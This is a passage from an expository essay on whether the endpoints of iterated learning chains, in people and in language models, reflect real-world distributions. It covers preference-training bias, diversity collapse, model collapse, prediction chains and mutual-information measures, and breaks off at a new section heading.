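The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score that reflects people's ratings (it is unrelated to the reporting probability $r(e)$ above), and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the base model. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the ratings as the evidence. A summariser trained this way no longer has the prior it learned from text alone.

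Ratings can favour common phrasing for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text, and $\epsilon$ is noise. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. People still tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured how typical the text was.

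Putting this reward into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is greater than one, and common answers become more common. Suppose a base model ends 80 percent of its summaries of ferry groundings with "no one was hurt" and the rest with some other phrase, and raters find both endings equally useful. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is 2 and the share ending with "no one was hurt" rises to 94 percent. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the exponent is 5 and the share is 99.9 percent. This can happen even if the raters have no beliefs about ferries, as long as they slightly prefer familiar sentences and can't check which ending is true.

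This matters for the premise that whatever a learner acquires from a regularity reflects that regularity. The expectation in this example still comes from ferry accidents, but its strength now depends mostly on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Greedy decoding also exaggerates the most common ending, but an experimenter can undo that by sampling instead. Sampling doesn't undo the exaggeration from preference training, because the distribution being sampled is already exaggerated.

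Researchers disagree about which part of later training reduces variety most. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in its account pushes models towards majority preferences, and proposes a method that separates the two effects. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could trace the loss stage by stage because the developers of the open model family Olmo 3 released its intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including three summarisation tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

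| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. Think lost most of its variety before any preference training, when it learned from worked answers by only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader mixture and lost much more at the preference stage, with the largest effects on summarisation and reasoning about code. RL-Zero skipped both stages and used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. Preference training is therefore one of several causes, and the choice of training examples can matter more.

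The variety of wording in Olmo's answers stayed about the same or rose while the variety of meaning fell, so a set of summaries may look diverse and still make the same claims. But a loss of diversity is not always a loss of information, since Karouzos and colleagues attribute more than half of the drop on one set of programming problems to the disappearance of wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are too varied on some datasets.

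The names in machine-written fiction may be a more specific sign of later training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which each model has its own recognisable habits, with Google's Gemma models often using "Elara" and others "Elias". If such names reflected how often parents choose them, different models should use the same ones most. If a chain of story summaries settled on a heroine called Elara, her name would be evidence about the model but hardly any evidence about what women are called.

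Some of the original prior survives, though. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot repair the loss, but they tested a different prompt change, which stopped models from reasoning before they answered, so both results can be correct. A model may be able to draw on more than one set of expectations, with the prompt helping to determine which one the endpoint of a chain reflects.

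### Chains that retrain the model

A different kind of chain gives some idea of what repeated learning does to language. When developers train a model on its own output, and then train another model on that model's output, the text gradually becomes less varied. This is called model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare it with the way a language passes from one generation of speakers to the next. They trained a model on 50,000 passages of ordinary text, had it write 50,000 new passages, trained the next model on those, and continued for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model, either LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B, so every learner had the same initial prior, as in the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish.

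In these studies, each generation of text changes the weights of the model that writes the next one, which does not happen in a chain of summaries. Their results show the effects of repeated training and do not directly describe what happens to a summary.

Guo and colleagues ran each chain five times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices in training and writing. The runs became more alike over ten generations, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. But the five runs of a chain started from the same kind of text, so this does not show that different sources lead to the same place. They tested that more directly in a second experiment, which began with artificial text in which every verb was regular and every sentence followed a fixed pattern. On a measure of how systematically sentence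 form matches meaning, the artificial text started at 0.52 and ordinary text at 0.41, but the two chains ended at 0.33 and 0.31.

In the state that the chains approached, most sentences put the subject before the verb and the verb before the object. The share of regular forms among a chosen set of English verbs rose from 62 to 87 percent, with sentences such as "She wringed the cloth and hung it on the line". The number of different words fell by half. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was the captain who stayed" disappeared early, while plain statements survived.

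Guo and colleagues suggest that this state can be read as the model's implicit prior over language. If so, the prior is not a faithful copy of the training text, let alone of the world. In ordinary English writing, regular forms make up 61 percent for the same set of verbs, and "wringed" prevailed in the chain because of a general preference for simple rules. That preference was useful for learning English, but in the chain it led to far more regular forms than English speakers write.

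The result may not be a prior at all. Guo and colleagues call the match with the theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence, and estimate that the chains would need about 17 generations to get 95 percent of the way to their final state. The sampling temperature also affected the outcome. After ten generations, the share of regular verbs was 92 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 81 percent at 1.0. Some of the regularity therefore came from sampling settings that suppress rare words in every round.

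The drift slowed in one version where a larger model scored each passage on whether its content was recoverable and consistent, and only the best 70 percent went on to the next generation. The share of regular verbs then reached 71 percent instead of 87. Discarding 30 percent of passages at random had almost no effect.

### A prior that stops at a date

The training text $D$ ends on some date and the weights are fixed once training finishes, while the world keeps changing. Suppose that ferry groundings injured somebody in 20 percent of cases until a new rule about seating and handrails cut the rate to 5 percent. A model whose training ended the month before the rule took effect will keep assigning a 20 percent probability to injury for as long as anyone uses it. That probability still reflects the world in the weak sense, but it no longer matches the current injury rate.

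The prior can also be out of date on the day training ends. If the training text contains twenty years of reports at the old rate and one year at the new rate, with the same number of reports each year, the average is 19.3 percent. Gordon and Van Durme give a political example from the years after Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush. Many old pages still named Bush as president, and a system that counted them would have named the wrong president. A reader can find the right one by using the dates on the pages as well as the counts.

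A single source can correct an outdated expectation because it may be newer than anything in the training text. The first summary of a report on the new handrails may well include the lower injury rate. But in a chain of summaries that drifts towards the prior, new information is especially at risk of being lost because it is unlikely under the prior. Even if the prior was accurate when the model was trained, summaries that drift towards it will eventually be wrong about what has changed since.

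### Whether writing habits count as world structure

A defender of the learned-prior argument can reply that writing habits are also facts about the world. Editors do end accident reports with "no one was hurt", just as ferries do run onto sandbanks, and people do prefer familiar sentences. If the prior contains these habits as well as injury rates, it contains more of the world, and an endpoint that reflects them still reflects something real.

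The habits of editors do help to cause the training text, and for some purposes that is enough to count them as "world structure". A linguist who studies the style of news reports could learn about those habits from a model's endpoints even if the injury rates were wrong. But if the term includes editors' habits for that reason, it must also include spam, copying errors and the tastes of the people who rated answers. It must even include causal masking, since engineers chose it. On this definition an endpoint could not fail to reflect world structure, because everything in a model has some cause.

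If "the world" includes people's choices about what to write, the argument succeeds whatever the model learns. "No one was hurt" in a summary of a ferry grounding would reflect the world if most groundings were harmless, but also if most injured someone and editors left that out. An insurer setting ferry premiums couldn't use the claim that the summary reflects the world, because it wouldn't know whether it had learned about ferries or about newspapers. The natural abstraction hypothesis also depends on the narrower meaning of "the world", which covers only regularities that hold whether or not anyone writes about them.

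A better reply, which keeps the narrow meaning, is that writing habits are often regular enough to correct for. If newspapers report only a quarter of harmless groundings, a reader can count each harmless report four times, and the misleading injury rate of 50 percent becomes 20 percent again. Very large models may do something similar when they give the right colour for a banana. But the factor of four has to come from evidence other than the number of reports, such as a coastguard's records, and a model can use it only if its training text contained that evidence. Even then, a model that gives the correct injury rate when asked may still end its summaries with the phrase that ends most reports.

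## Experiments in which prior-driven endpoints match the world, and where they fail to

Several experiments use chains of numerical predictions in place of summaries, because numbers are easier to check against the facts than a phrase such as "no one was hurt". There are records of how long people live and how long films last. A person or a model predicts a number from a small piece of information, and a computer program uses the prediction to produce the next piece. The experimenters then compare the numbers at the end of the chain with the real ones.

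### Two explanations for good guesses

A friend reads out her favourite line of poetry and mentions that it is line 5. How long is the poem? Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum put questions like this to large groups of people in 2006. A Bayesian reader would combine a prior over poem lengths with the assumption that every line of a poem is equally likely to be the favourite. A poem of $T$ lines then has a chance of $1/T$ of supplying line $t$, so

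$$P(T\mid t)\propto\frac{P(T)}{T}\quad\text{for }T\ge t,$$

and any poem shorter than $t$ lines has a probability of zero. For several everyday quantities, the median answers of the groups came close to those of a Bayesian reader who knew the real distribution. This suggested that people carry fairly accurate distributions in their heads.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, doubted that any single person knows so much. They recall that when visitors to an English livestock show in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was only one pound off, which doesn't show that each visitor knew much about oxen. Mozer and colleagues simulated people who remember only two cases of each kind. Asked to predict the length of a poem from being told about line 5, such a person ignores any remembered poem that is too short and gives the length of the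 shortest one left. If neither poem is long enough, the person adds 30 percent to the number in the question. The medians of these simulated crowds fitted the 2006 answers better than the Bayesian model did for six of the eight quantities.

The rule did worst on lifespans, where it predicted that a man of 96 would live to almost 125. Adding 3 percent instead of 30 fixed the error. Lewandowsky and colleagues replied that knowing how much to add for each kind of quantity is itself knowledge of the distribution.

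A chain of guesses can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose that half of all poems have 10 lines and half have 40. After each guess of a poem's length, a program picks a random line number from a poem of that length and asks for another guess. A Bayesian who is given a number up to 10 assigns the short poem a probability of 80 percent, and one who is given a higher number is certain that the poem is long. If the Bayesian samples guesses from these probabilities, a guess of 10 is followed by a guess of 40 with a probability of 20 percent. After a guess of 40, the line number is 10 or lower a quarter of the time, so the next guess is 10 with a probability of 20 percent as well. In the long run, half the guesses are 10 and half are 40, as in the prior.

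By contrast, a person who remembers one poem of each length and follows the rule of Mozer and colleagues can get stuck at 10. After they first give that answer, every later question is about one of the first ten lines, and the answer stays at 10.

### What people's predictions settle into

Lewandowsky and colleagues ran such chains with 35 people from two university communities, in Western Australia and Louisiana. Each person completed eight chains alone, one for each quantity, so the result could not come from averaging across people. Each chain had 20 predictions, and the questions from all eight chains appeared in random order. The program drew each new number at random between zero and the person's previous answer in that chain. Each chain began from one of five starting values, which ranged from low to very high for that quantity.

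Within one to four rounds, the answers of people given different starting values no longer differed significantly. The test had only about seven people for each starting value and a strict significance threshold, so it would have missed moderate differences, and convergence may have taken more rounds. But the main analysis used only the last ten predictions of each chain, which leaves a good margin for slower convergence.

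Lewandowsky and colleagues left out telephone waiting times, whose real distribution nobody knew, and the length of marriages, which differs between Australia and the United States. The table gives their results for the other six quantities. The errors measure how far the predicted distribution was from people's answers, percentile by percentile.

| Quantity | Rounds to convergence | r² with the Bayesian model | Error of the Bayesian model | Error with two remembered cases |
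|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 2 | .99 | $34.6 million | $125.2 million |
| Length of poems | 2 | .98 | 3.6 lines | 2.9 lines |
| Men's lifespans | 2 | .95 | 7.4 years | 6.4 years |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 1 | .99 | 3.3 years | 16.9 years |
| Film running times | 1 | .79 | 10.7 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Cake baking times | 3 | .89 | 7.0 minutes | 10.9 minutes |

The account in which people remember two cases did slightly better on poems and lifespans and worse on everything else. Individuals' answers were stronger evidence against it. In simulations, at least 94 percent of people with two memories gave a constant answer after ten rounds for every quantity except film takings, where 77 percent did. Real people kept responding to the number in the question. For each extra million dollars a film had taken so far, they raised their prediction of its total by $860,000 on average, and only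 one of the 35 did not raise it. For running times, 16 people gave flat or falling predictions, but a Bayesian would hardly react there either, because a film that has been on for 20 minutes and one that has been on for 40 will probably both last about two hours.

The result does not prove that people store whole distributions. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that someone who remembers many cases and samples a few of them anew for each question would produce the same chains. The learned-prior argument holds under either account, because in both, a person's experience of real films and poems shapes an endpoint that no longer depends on the starting value.

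The six chains also ended in six different distributions, although the same people produced all of them in one sitting. Tiredness or a general liking for easy numbers would have pushed the chains towards similar answers, so the differences must come from people's expectations about films, cakes and kings.

### How good the match is

The r² values overstate the match. A squared correlation is close to 1 whenever the percentiles of two distributions lie near a straight line, even if one set of answers is twice as large as the other. The errors in the table do reflect such differences in size, and an error of $34.6 million is not small for film takings.

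The comparison is also with the Bayesian model's predictions for the numbers that participants saw, not with the records. This corrects for the small number of trials, but those numbers came from the participants' own earlier answers. Someone who thinks poems are longer than they are will get higher line numbers in later questions, which raises the model's predictions for those questions, so the predictions include part of the person's mistake. When Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the answers directly with the real distributions, people had the spread wrong for film takings and reigns, and apparently the shape wrong for running times and baking times.

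The near-perfect score for pharaohs is odd, since most people know far more about films than about ancient Egypt. Mozer and colleagues give a likely reason. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the actual record of reigns fitted people's answers poorly, so they replaced it with a hypothetical curve. They set its mean to people's estimate of the average reign and adjusted its remaining parameter to fit people's answers. Lewandowsky and colleagues list the actual distribution as a curve from the same family. If they reused the fitted curve, the score of .99 shows that one group of people agreed with another, and is little evidence that people know how long pharaohs reigned.

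Without the pharaohs, the endpoints still resemble the world at least roughly for five quantities. Lewandowsky and colleagues also concede that nobody can observe a person's prior separately from how the person turns it into answers, so a wrong prior and an unusual way of answering could in principle cancel out. But since the endpoints resemble the real distributions, people at least behave as if they were sampling with roughly the right prior.

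### The same questions for GPT-4

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 the same six questions, running 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1 so that the model would sample its answers. This was apparently the first test of a language model's everyday predictions in this way, though Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins had run a different kind of chain with BERT, an older model, in 2022.

For every quantity, GPT-4's most common answers matched those of the people in the 2009 experiment, but the spread sometimes differed, especially for pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate the reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and Zhu and Griffiths judged GPT-4's endpoints more appropriate. This slightly supports the learned-prior argument. A model that only copied the average person's guesses would have repeated the mistake, whereas text about Egypt contains the actual lengths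 of the reigns.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the 2009 results. Zhu and Griffiths had the human data only as published graphs and compared the distributions by eye. They also compared GPT-4 mainly with people, so a mistake it shared with them would have counted as a success. Some chains were barely long enough. All of them stopped after 12 rounds, and Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains for poem lengths took 10 rounds to converge and those for film takings took 11.

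A peak in such a distribution may also come from a model's tendency to produce common numbers. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), a small version of Llama 3 tended to answer with common numbers, such as multiples of ten, when it had to count identical letters. If GPT-4 has a similar tendency, a peak at 80 in a chain about lifespans partly reflects how often people write "80".

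Zhu and Griffiths tested in one domain whether GPT-4 actually uses the endpoint. They ran chains in which GPT-4 judged how strongly an invented protein switches a gene on or off. Then they asked it for new judgements and tried to predict them with Bayesian models. One used the chain's endpoint as its prior, and another used a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene on, the endpoint gave a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, and the uniform prior gave 0.85. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The endpoint was therefore only a little more useful than the uniform prior.

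The chains settled just as well on questions that have no answer yet. Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They asked similar questions about carbon emissions and a colony on Mars. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for the colony. None of these events has happened, so the model had no frequencies to learn, and the endpoints can reflect only what people have written and what the model inferred from it. These chains cannot be distinguished by their behaviour from the chain about lifespans.

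### Coins that always land the same way

The result hardest to reconcile with the learned-prior argument comes from an experiment with simulated coin flips. In each round of a chain, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in 10 flips and predicted the number in 100 further flips. A program then simulated 10 flips of a coin with the predicted chance of heads and gave GPT-4 the result in the next round. Over 12 rounds, the predictions moved towards the extremes until those in most chains were close to 0 or 100 heads, although real coins land heads about half the time.

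Zhu and Griffiths treat this U-shaped distribution as a prior that GPT-4 shares with people. In earlier experiments, people's estimates of how often each of two words named an object also drifted towards "always" and "never". That makes sense for words, since speakers usually settle on one name for a thing. The prompt in the coin task may have encouraged the same expectation, because it asked the model to "evaluate the bias in a coin", which people don't ask about a coin they know to be fair. On this reading, the endpoint matches a regularity in the world, but one about proportions in general, so somebody who took it as information about coins would still be wrong.

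In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) explain the U-shape without any such prior. Suppose a model simply repeats the observed share, so that 7 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 70 in 100. The next 10 flips may give 8 heads by chance, and the model then predicts 80. The chain wanders up and down until one set of flips happens to be all heads or all tails. From then on, the model predicts 100 or 0 every time, and the program produces only heads or only tails.

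If $p$ is the predicted share of heads in one round and $p'$ the share in the next, the average of $p'(1-p')$ is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)p(1-p).$$

This quantity is zero only when the coin always lands the same way, and it shrinks by a tenth each round. After 12 rounds it is 28 percent of its starting value, so the chains move gradually toward all heads or all tails, as GPT-4's did. The rule is not biased toward heads or tails, so the average of $p$ does not change. A chain that starts from 3 heads in 10 therefore ends at all heads 30 percent of the time.

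That last prediction gives Cui and Yu a test. If the model samples from a posterior, its endpoints should not depend on the starting value, and if it repeats the observed share, they should. They ran the coin chain with six models from 2024:

- GPT-4o-mini depended on the starting value much as the copying rule predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended in a bell shape around one half, wherever they had started.
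- Llama 3.1 70B also forgot its starting value, but favoured low shares of heads.
- GPT-4o ended almost entirely at 100 heads. It avoided ever predicting 0 heads, so a chain that reached all tails could escape, but a chain that reached all heads could not.
- The small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the other extreme.

For life expectancy, all the models converged to similar distributions. None of them just repeated the observed number, which would have meant predicting that everyone dies at their present age.

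Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the copying explanation of the original result is likely but unproven. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 30, 50 and 70 percent heads. Because these average to 50, copying would send about equal numbers of chains to each extreme, as would a symmetrical U-shaped prior. Their convergence estimate doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because they estimate that the chains converged in a single round but also describe the distribution as shifting gradually over the 12 rounds.

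GPT-4o's only visible preference was a reluctance to predict 0 heads, which is reasonable because even a biased coin seldom produces 100 tails. Repetition turned this preference into an endpoint of 100 heads, a result that hardly any real coin would produce.

### An accurate prior is not enough

The models might disagree about coins because some have learned more accurate expectations than others. But learners with the same accurate prior can also reach different endpoints. Suppose 60 percent of ferry groundings happen at night and 40 percent by day, and everyone in a chain of readers knows this. Each reader gets one hint about when a particular grounding happened, forms a view, and passes on a new hint that is right with a fixed probability.

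If the hints are right 55 percent of the time, a hint of daylight leaves night as the likelier possibility, because

$$0.6\times0.45=0.27\quad\text{is more than}\quad 0.4\times0.55=0.22.$$

A reader who always picks the more likely story will therefore say "night" whatever the hint. If the hints are right 70 percent of the time, the two products are 0.18 and 0.28, so the same reader will say "day". Every reader then believes the latest hint, and the chain ends up evenly split, as it did for the ferry readers who went by the tone of the last message. Readers who sample from their posterior end at the true 60 percent in both cases.

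| Way of choosing | Hints right 55% of the time | Hints right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the posterior | 60% night, 40% day | 60% night, 40% day |
| Picking the likelier story | 100% night, 0% day | 50% night, 50% day |

The change comes at 60 percent, where the hints begin to outweigh the prior. Below that point, picking always produces the option the prior favors, even though the prior favors it only moderately. Above it, the prior's preference has no visible effect on the result.

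The example also shows a limit of Cui and Yu's test. In both columns, the chains of readers who pick end the same way wherever they start, so the test would count these readers as sampling. Cui and Yu accept that a deterministic rule might pass in this way, but take it as a sign that the model has a specific prior. But in the 70 percent case, any prior from 30 to 70 percent would lead to an even split. The bell shapes of the two Claude models are similarly ambiguous. A model that always answered halfway between the observed share and 50 percent would produce a bell around one half from any starting point, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of that spread would come from the randomness of ten flips and the halfway rule, so it wouldn't measure the model's uncertainty about coins.

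Zhu and Griffiths assume that a language model chooses a hypothesis by sampling from its posterior. But Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that a model reading examples written by a copy of itself in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and then writes new examples from it. They prove that, under their assumptions, a chain of such learners ends with one hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This resembles the 55 percent case above. The 70 percent case does not end this way because a single strong hint can always overturn the prior. Ren, Guo and colleagues also note that the effect can be useful, since a chain will make a correct rule dominant if the model slightly prefers it to a wrong one. If two rules are both good, however, the chain may lose the slightly less probable one.

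A model may not follow either rule consistently. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked models to make predictions with a simple linear formula, before and after showing them data. From these predictions, they inferred the prior and posterior the models seemed to be using. On real datasets, applying Bayes' rule to the inferred prior gave the inferred posterior only some of the time. The convergence theorem requires every learner in the chain to follow Bayes' rule, so a chain run with a model that doesn't may settle on something other than the model's prior.

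### Learners with different experience

Even when a chain ends at the prior, the prior reflects what a particular learner has encountered. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues showed this with rhythms in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (2024). A listener hears a repeating pattern of three clicks, with random gaps that add up to two seconds, and taps along to it. The tapped pattern becomes the next one to copy, and this continues for five rounds. They tested 39 groups in 15 countries, including university students, professional musicians and members of small Indigenous societies.

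The random starting patterns favoured no rhythm, but in every group at least 61 percent of the final patterns fell within a third of the space of possible rhythms. They clustered around simple ratios such as 1:1:1, where all the gaps are equal, or 1:1:2, where the last gap is twice as long as the others. The importance of each ratio varied between groups, often in line with local music.

The endpoints vary from place to place, which suggests that musical experience shapes them. If they had been identical everywhere, it would have been hard to tell whether people had learned them. The origin of the shared preference for simple ratios is less certain. It could be a built-in bias, or it could come from features that the music of all these places has in common. Listeners may also shape the music. Jacoby and colleagues think it plausible that people's preference for a few distinct rhythms keeps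 musical traditions stable across generations. A match between an endpoint and the local music therefore doesn't show which influenced the other. Language models raise the same difficulty, because they learn from text that people's expectations helped to shape.

The rhythm study also shows how the effects of shared experience can look universal. Jacoby and colleagues included students and online participants from several countries, who had probably heard more Western music than other people nearby. Josh McDermott, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2024) that when scientists test only such people, "things look a lot more homogenous". If the researchers had compared only students, they might have mistaken the influence of global pop music for a feature of the human mind.

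Language models that learned from broadly similar text may agree for the same reason, but they can also have different priors. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, estimate priors without a chain, directly from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. They treat the model's preference on question $i$ as a sum,

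$$y_i=u+\delta_i+\eta_i,$$

where $u$ is the preference that the model brings to every question, $\delta_i$ is the evidence in this one, and $\eta_i$ is noise. All of these are logarithms of odds, for which Bayes' rule amounts to addition. The method does not require the model to reason by Bayes' rule, and Cheng and colleagues regard the resulting prior as a summary of the model's behaviour, which need not exist anywhere inside it.

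One experiment applied the method to shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The supposed coded messages were random letters, so no shift was a better answer than any other and the evidence term dropped out. Small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 still clearly favoured certain shifts, which differed between the models. Differing priors cannot all match the same facts, so the learned-prior argument has to be made separately for each model and subject.

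*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked nine open-weight models to state probabilities for choices of travel, restaurants and products. Its results cast doubt on the assumption that a language model has a single fixed prior about a subject. If rewording a question changes the prior, a chain will settle on the prior its prompt elicits.

### How far the modest conclusion holds

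The modest conclusion that endpoints carry information about the world holds up well for people, at least for quantities such as lifespans and film takings. For language models, the direct evidence is thinner. The chains about lifespans support the conclusion, but the chains about coins show that a settled endpoint can be badly wrong about the subject of the question.

An experiment that did not involve chains adds evidence that a model's learned expectations can be accurate. Capstick and colleagues asked language models to guess how strongly each of ten daily measurements, such as activity at home, would predict a urinary tract infection in people with dementia. The patients' data were private, so the models could not have seen them in training. When a simple statistical model used these guesses as its prior, it reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier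 in the study than it did without the guesses. The language models had evidently learned something true about infections that also applied to these unseen patients. However, the benefit came from combining the prior with new observations, and a chain that ends at its prior has lost the observation it started with.

The endpoint alone doesn't show whether a chain has settled on an answer that matches the world, as with the lifespans, or one that doesn't, as with the coins. Lewandowsky and colleagues could tell because they had box-office figures and mortality tables to compare with people's answers, but nobody has such data for most of what a summary contains. The experimental conditions were also more favourable to the argument than repeated summarising would be, because each answer was a single number, and a program, not the model, wrote the next question.

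## Telling an abstraction of one source from a general expectation

The experimenters who ran chains of predictions with people and with GPT-4 pooled the endpoints of many chains and compared them with records or with other people's answers. This comparison evaluates the collection as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular endpoint is related to the number that started its chain. The experimenters took the disappearance of the starting number as a sign that a chain had settled. To tell an abstraction of one source from a general expectation, we need one measure for the collection and another for the link between each endpoint and its source.

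### Match to the world and dependence on the source

Match to the world is how closely the distribution of endpoints agrees with the real distribution of cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common way to put a number on the gap. If $W(y)$ is the share of real cases with outcome $y$, and $E(y)$ is the share of endpoints that report it, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_y E(y)\log_2\frac{E(y)}{W(y)}.$$

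$D$ is zero when the two distributions are the same. If one ferry grounding in five injures somebody and one summary in five reports injuries, $D$ is zero, even if the summaries attribute the injuries to the wrong ships. If the summaries never report injuries, $D$ is 0.32.

Dependence on the source is how much an endpoint tells a reader about which source the chain started from. Its measure is the mutual information between the source $S$ and the endpoint $E$,

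$$I(S;E)=\sum_{s,e}p(s,e)\log_2\frac{p(s,e)}{p(s)\,p(e)},$$

which compares how often a source and an endpoint occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. It is zero if they are unrelated. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Two more clerks show how much the measures can differ. Both keep records of a hundred groundings, twenty of which injured somebody, and both receive messages whose tone is right nine times in ten. One clerk picks twenty ships at random and writes "somebody was hurt" for each. His records match the true injury rate exactly but contain no information about any particular ship. On average he is right about 68 of them, which is worse than the 80 a clerk would get right by always writing "no one was hurt".

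The other clerk reads every message but has the code backwards, so he records injuries when the tone is calm. He reports injuries on about 74 ships, a terrible match. But anyone who knows of his mistake can reverse his records and learn as much from them as if he had understood the code. His records carry 0.36 bits per ship about whether anyone was hurt, half of the 0.72 bits in a perfect record. Mutual information therefore measures what somebody could work out from an endpoint, and a false endpoint can score well on it.

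### A chain of gravestones

The predictions in the earlier chains were numbers, so we can calculate both measures exactly. Suppose the ages at which men die follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 years). Once a century, a mason replaces each man's gravestone. The old number has weathered, so the mason misreads it by a random error with a variance of 25. He knows the distribution of ages at death, so he applies Bayes' rule, draws an age at random from his posterior and carves it.

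For bell curves, the average of the posterior lies between the reading and the population mean. The weight on the reading is

$$\frac{100}{100+25}=0.8.$$

Each new stone therefore keeps, on average, 0.8 of the old stone's distance from 75. If a man died at age $s$, the expected age on his stone after $n$ replacements is $75+0.8^n(s-75)$. For a man who died at 40, the expected age is 47 after one replacement, 63.5 after five and 71.2 after ten.

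The graveyard as a whole doesn't change. The posterior has a variance of 20, so the variance of the new ages is

$$0.8^2\times(100+25)+20=100,$$

as it was before. A demographer who surveyed a large graveyard after a thousand years would get both the average lifespan and its spread right. A descendant looking for one man would learn almost nothing, because the mutual information between the man's real age and the age on his stone is

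$$I_n=-\tfrac12\log_2\left(1-0.8^{2n}\right),$$

which falls from 0.74 bits after one replacement to 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. If the descendant guesses from the stone whether the man died older or younger than average, the guess is right 80 percent of the time after one replacement, 61 percent after five and 53 percent after ten. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent.

A mason could also carve his best estimate, the average of the posterior, instead of a random sample from it. The expected ages stay the same, but both measures change.

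| Replacements | Bits about the man, ages drawn at random | Standard deviation of those ages | Bits about the man, best estimates | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 10.0 | 0.17 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 10.0 | 0.019 | 6.7 |

With these masons, carving best estimates is better for the descendant. After ten replacements, it preserves more than twice as much information about each man, because the mason adds no randomness of his own. But it ruins the demographer's survey, because the carved ages crowd together around 75. The demographer would conclude that about one man in 80 dies before 60, when the true figure is one in 15.

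The measures can also move in opposite directions within one chain. Suppose the men in one graveyard were all miners, who died at 60 on average, and the masons still assume the national mean of 75. After ten replacements, the average age on the stones is 73.4. That is much closer to the national mean, but nobody could learn from the stones that mining shortened men's lives.

### Why later rounds cannot recover what earlier rounds lost

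The decline in mutual information is an instance of a general result, the data processing inequality. Let $S$ be the source, $X$ the current summary and $Y$ the next one. Since the model writes $Y$ from $X$ alone,

$$I(S;Y)\le I(S;X).$$

The proof adds up the information that $X$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $S$ in two ways:

$$I(S;X)+I(S;Y\mid X)=I(S;Y)+I(S;X\mid Y).$$

The second term on the left, which is what $Y$ adds for a reader who already has $X$, is zero because the model had only $X$ to work from. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(S;Y)$ cannot be larger than $I(S;X)$. The two are equal when the new summary keeps everything in the old one that helps to identify the source. That happens at a fixed point, and also when a reader could reverse the model's rewording.

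The inequality holds no matter how capable the model is. A model given the summary "a ferry ran aground" can add that ferries carry lifejackets, which may well be true. But it would have added this for any source that led to the same summary, so the detail doesn't help identify the ferry.

A later summary can still be more accurate than an earlier one. If a misprint in the item put 430 passengers on a small island ferry, a model with a sensible prior might change the number to 43. That would improve the summary, but readers could no longer tell whether the item contained the misprint.

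### The same distinction in weather forecasting

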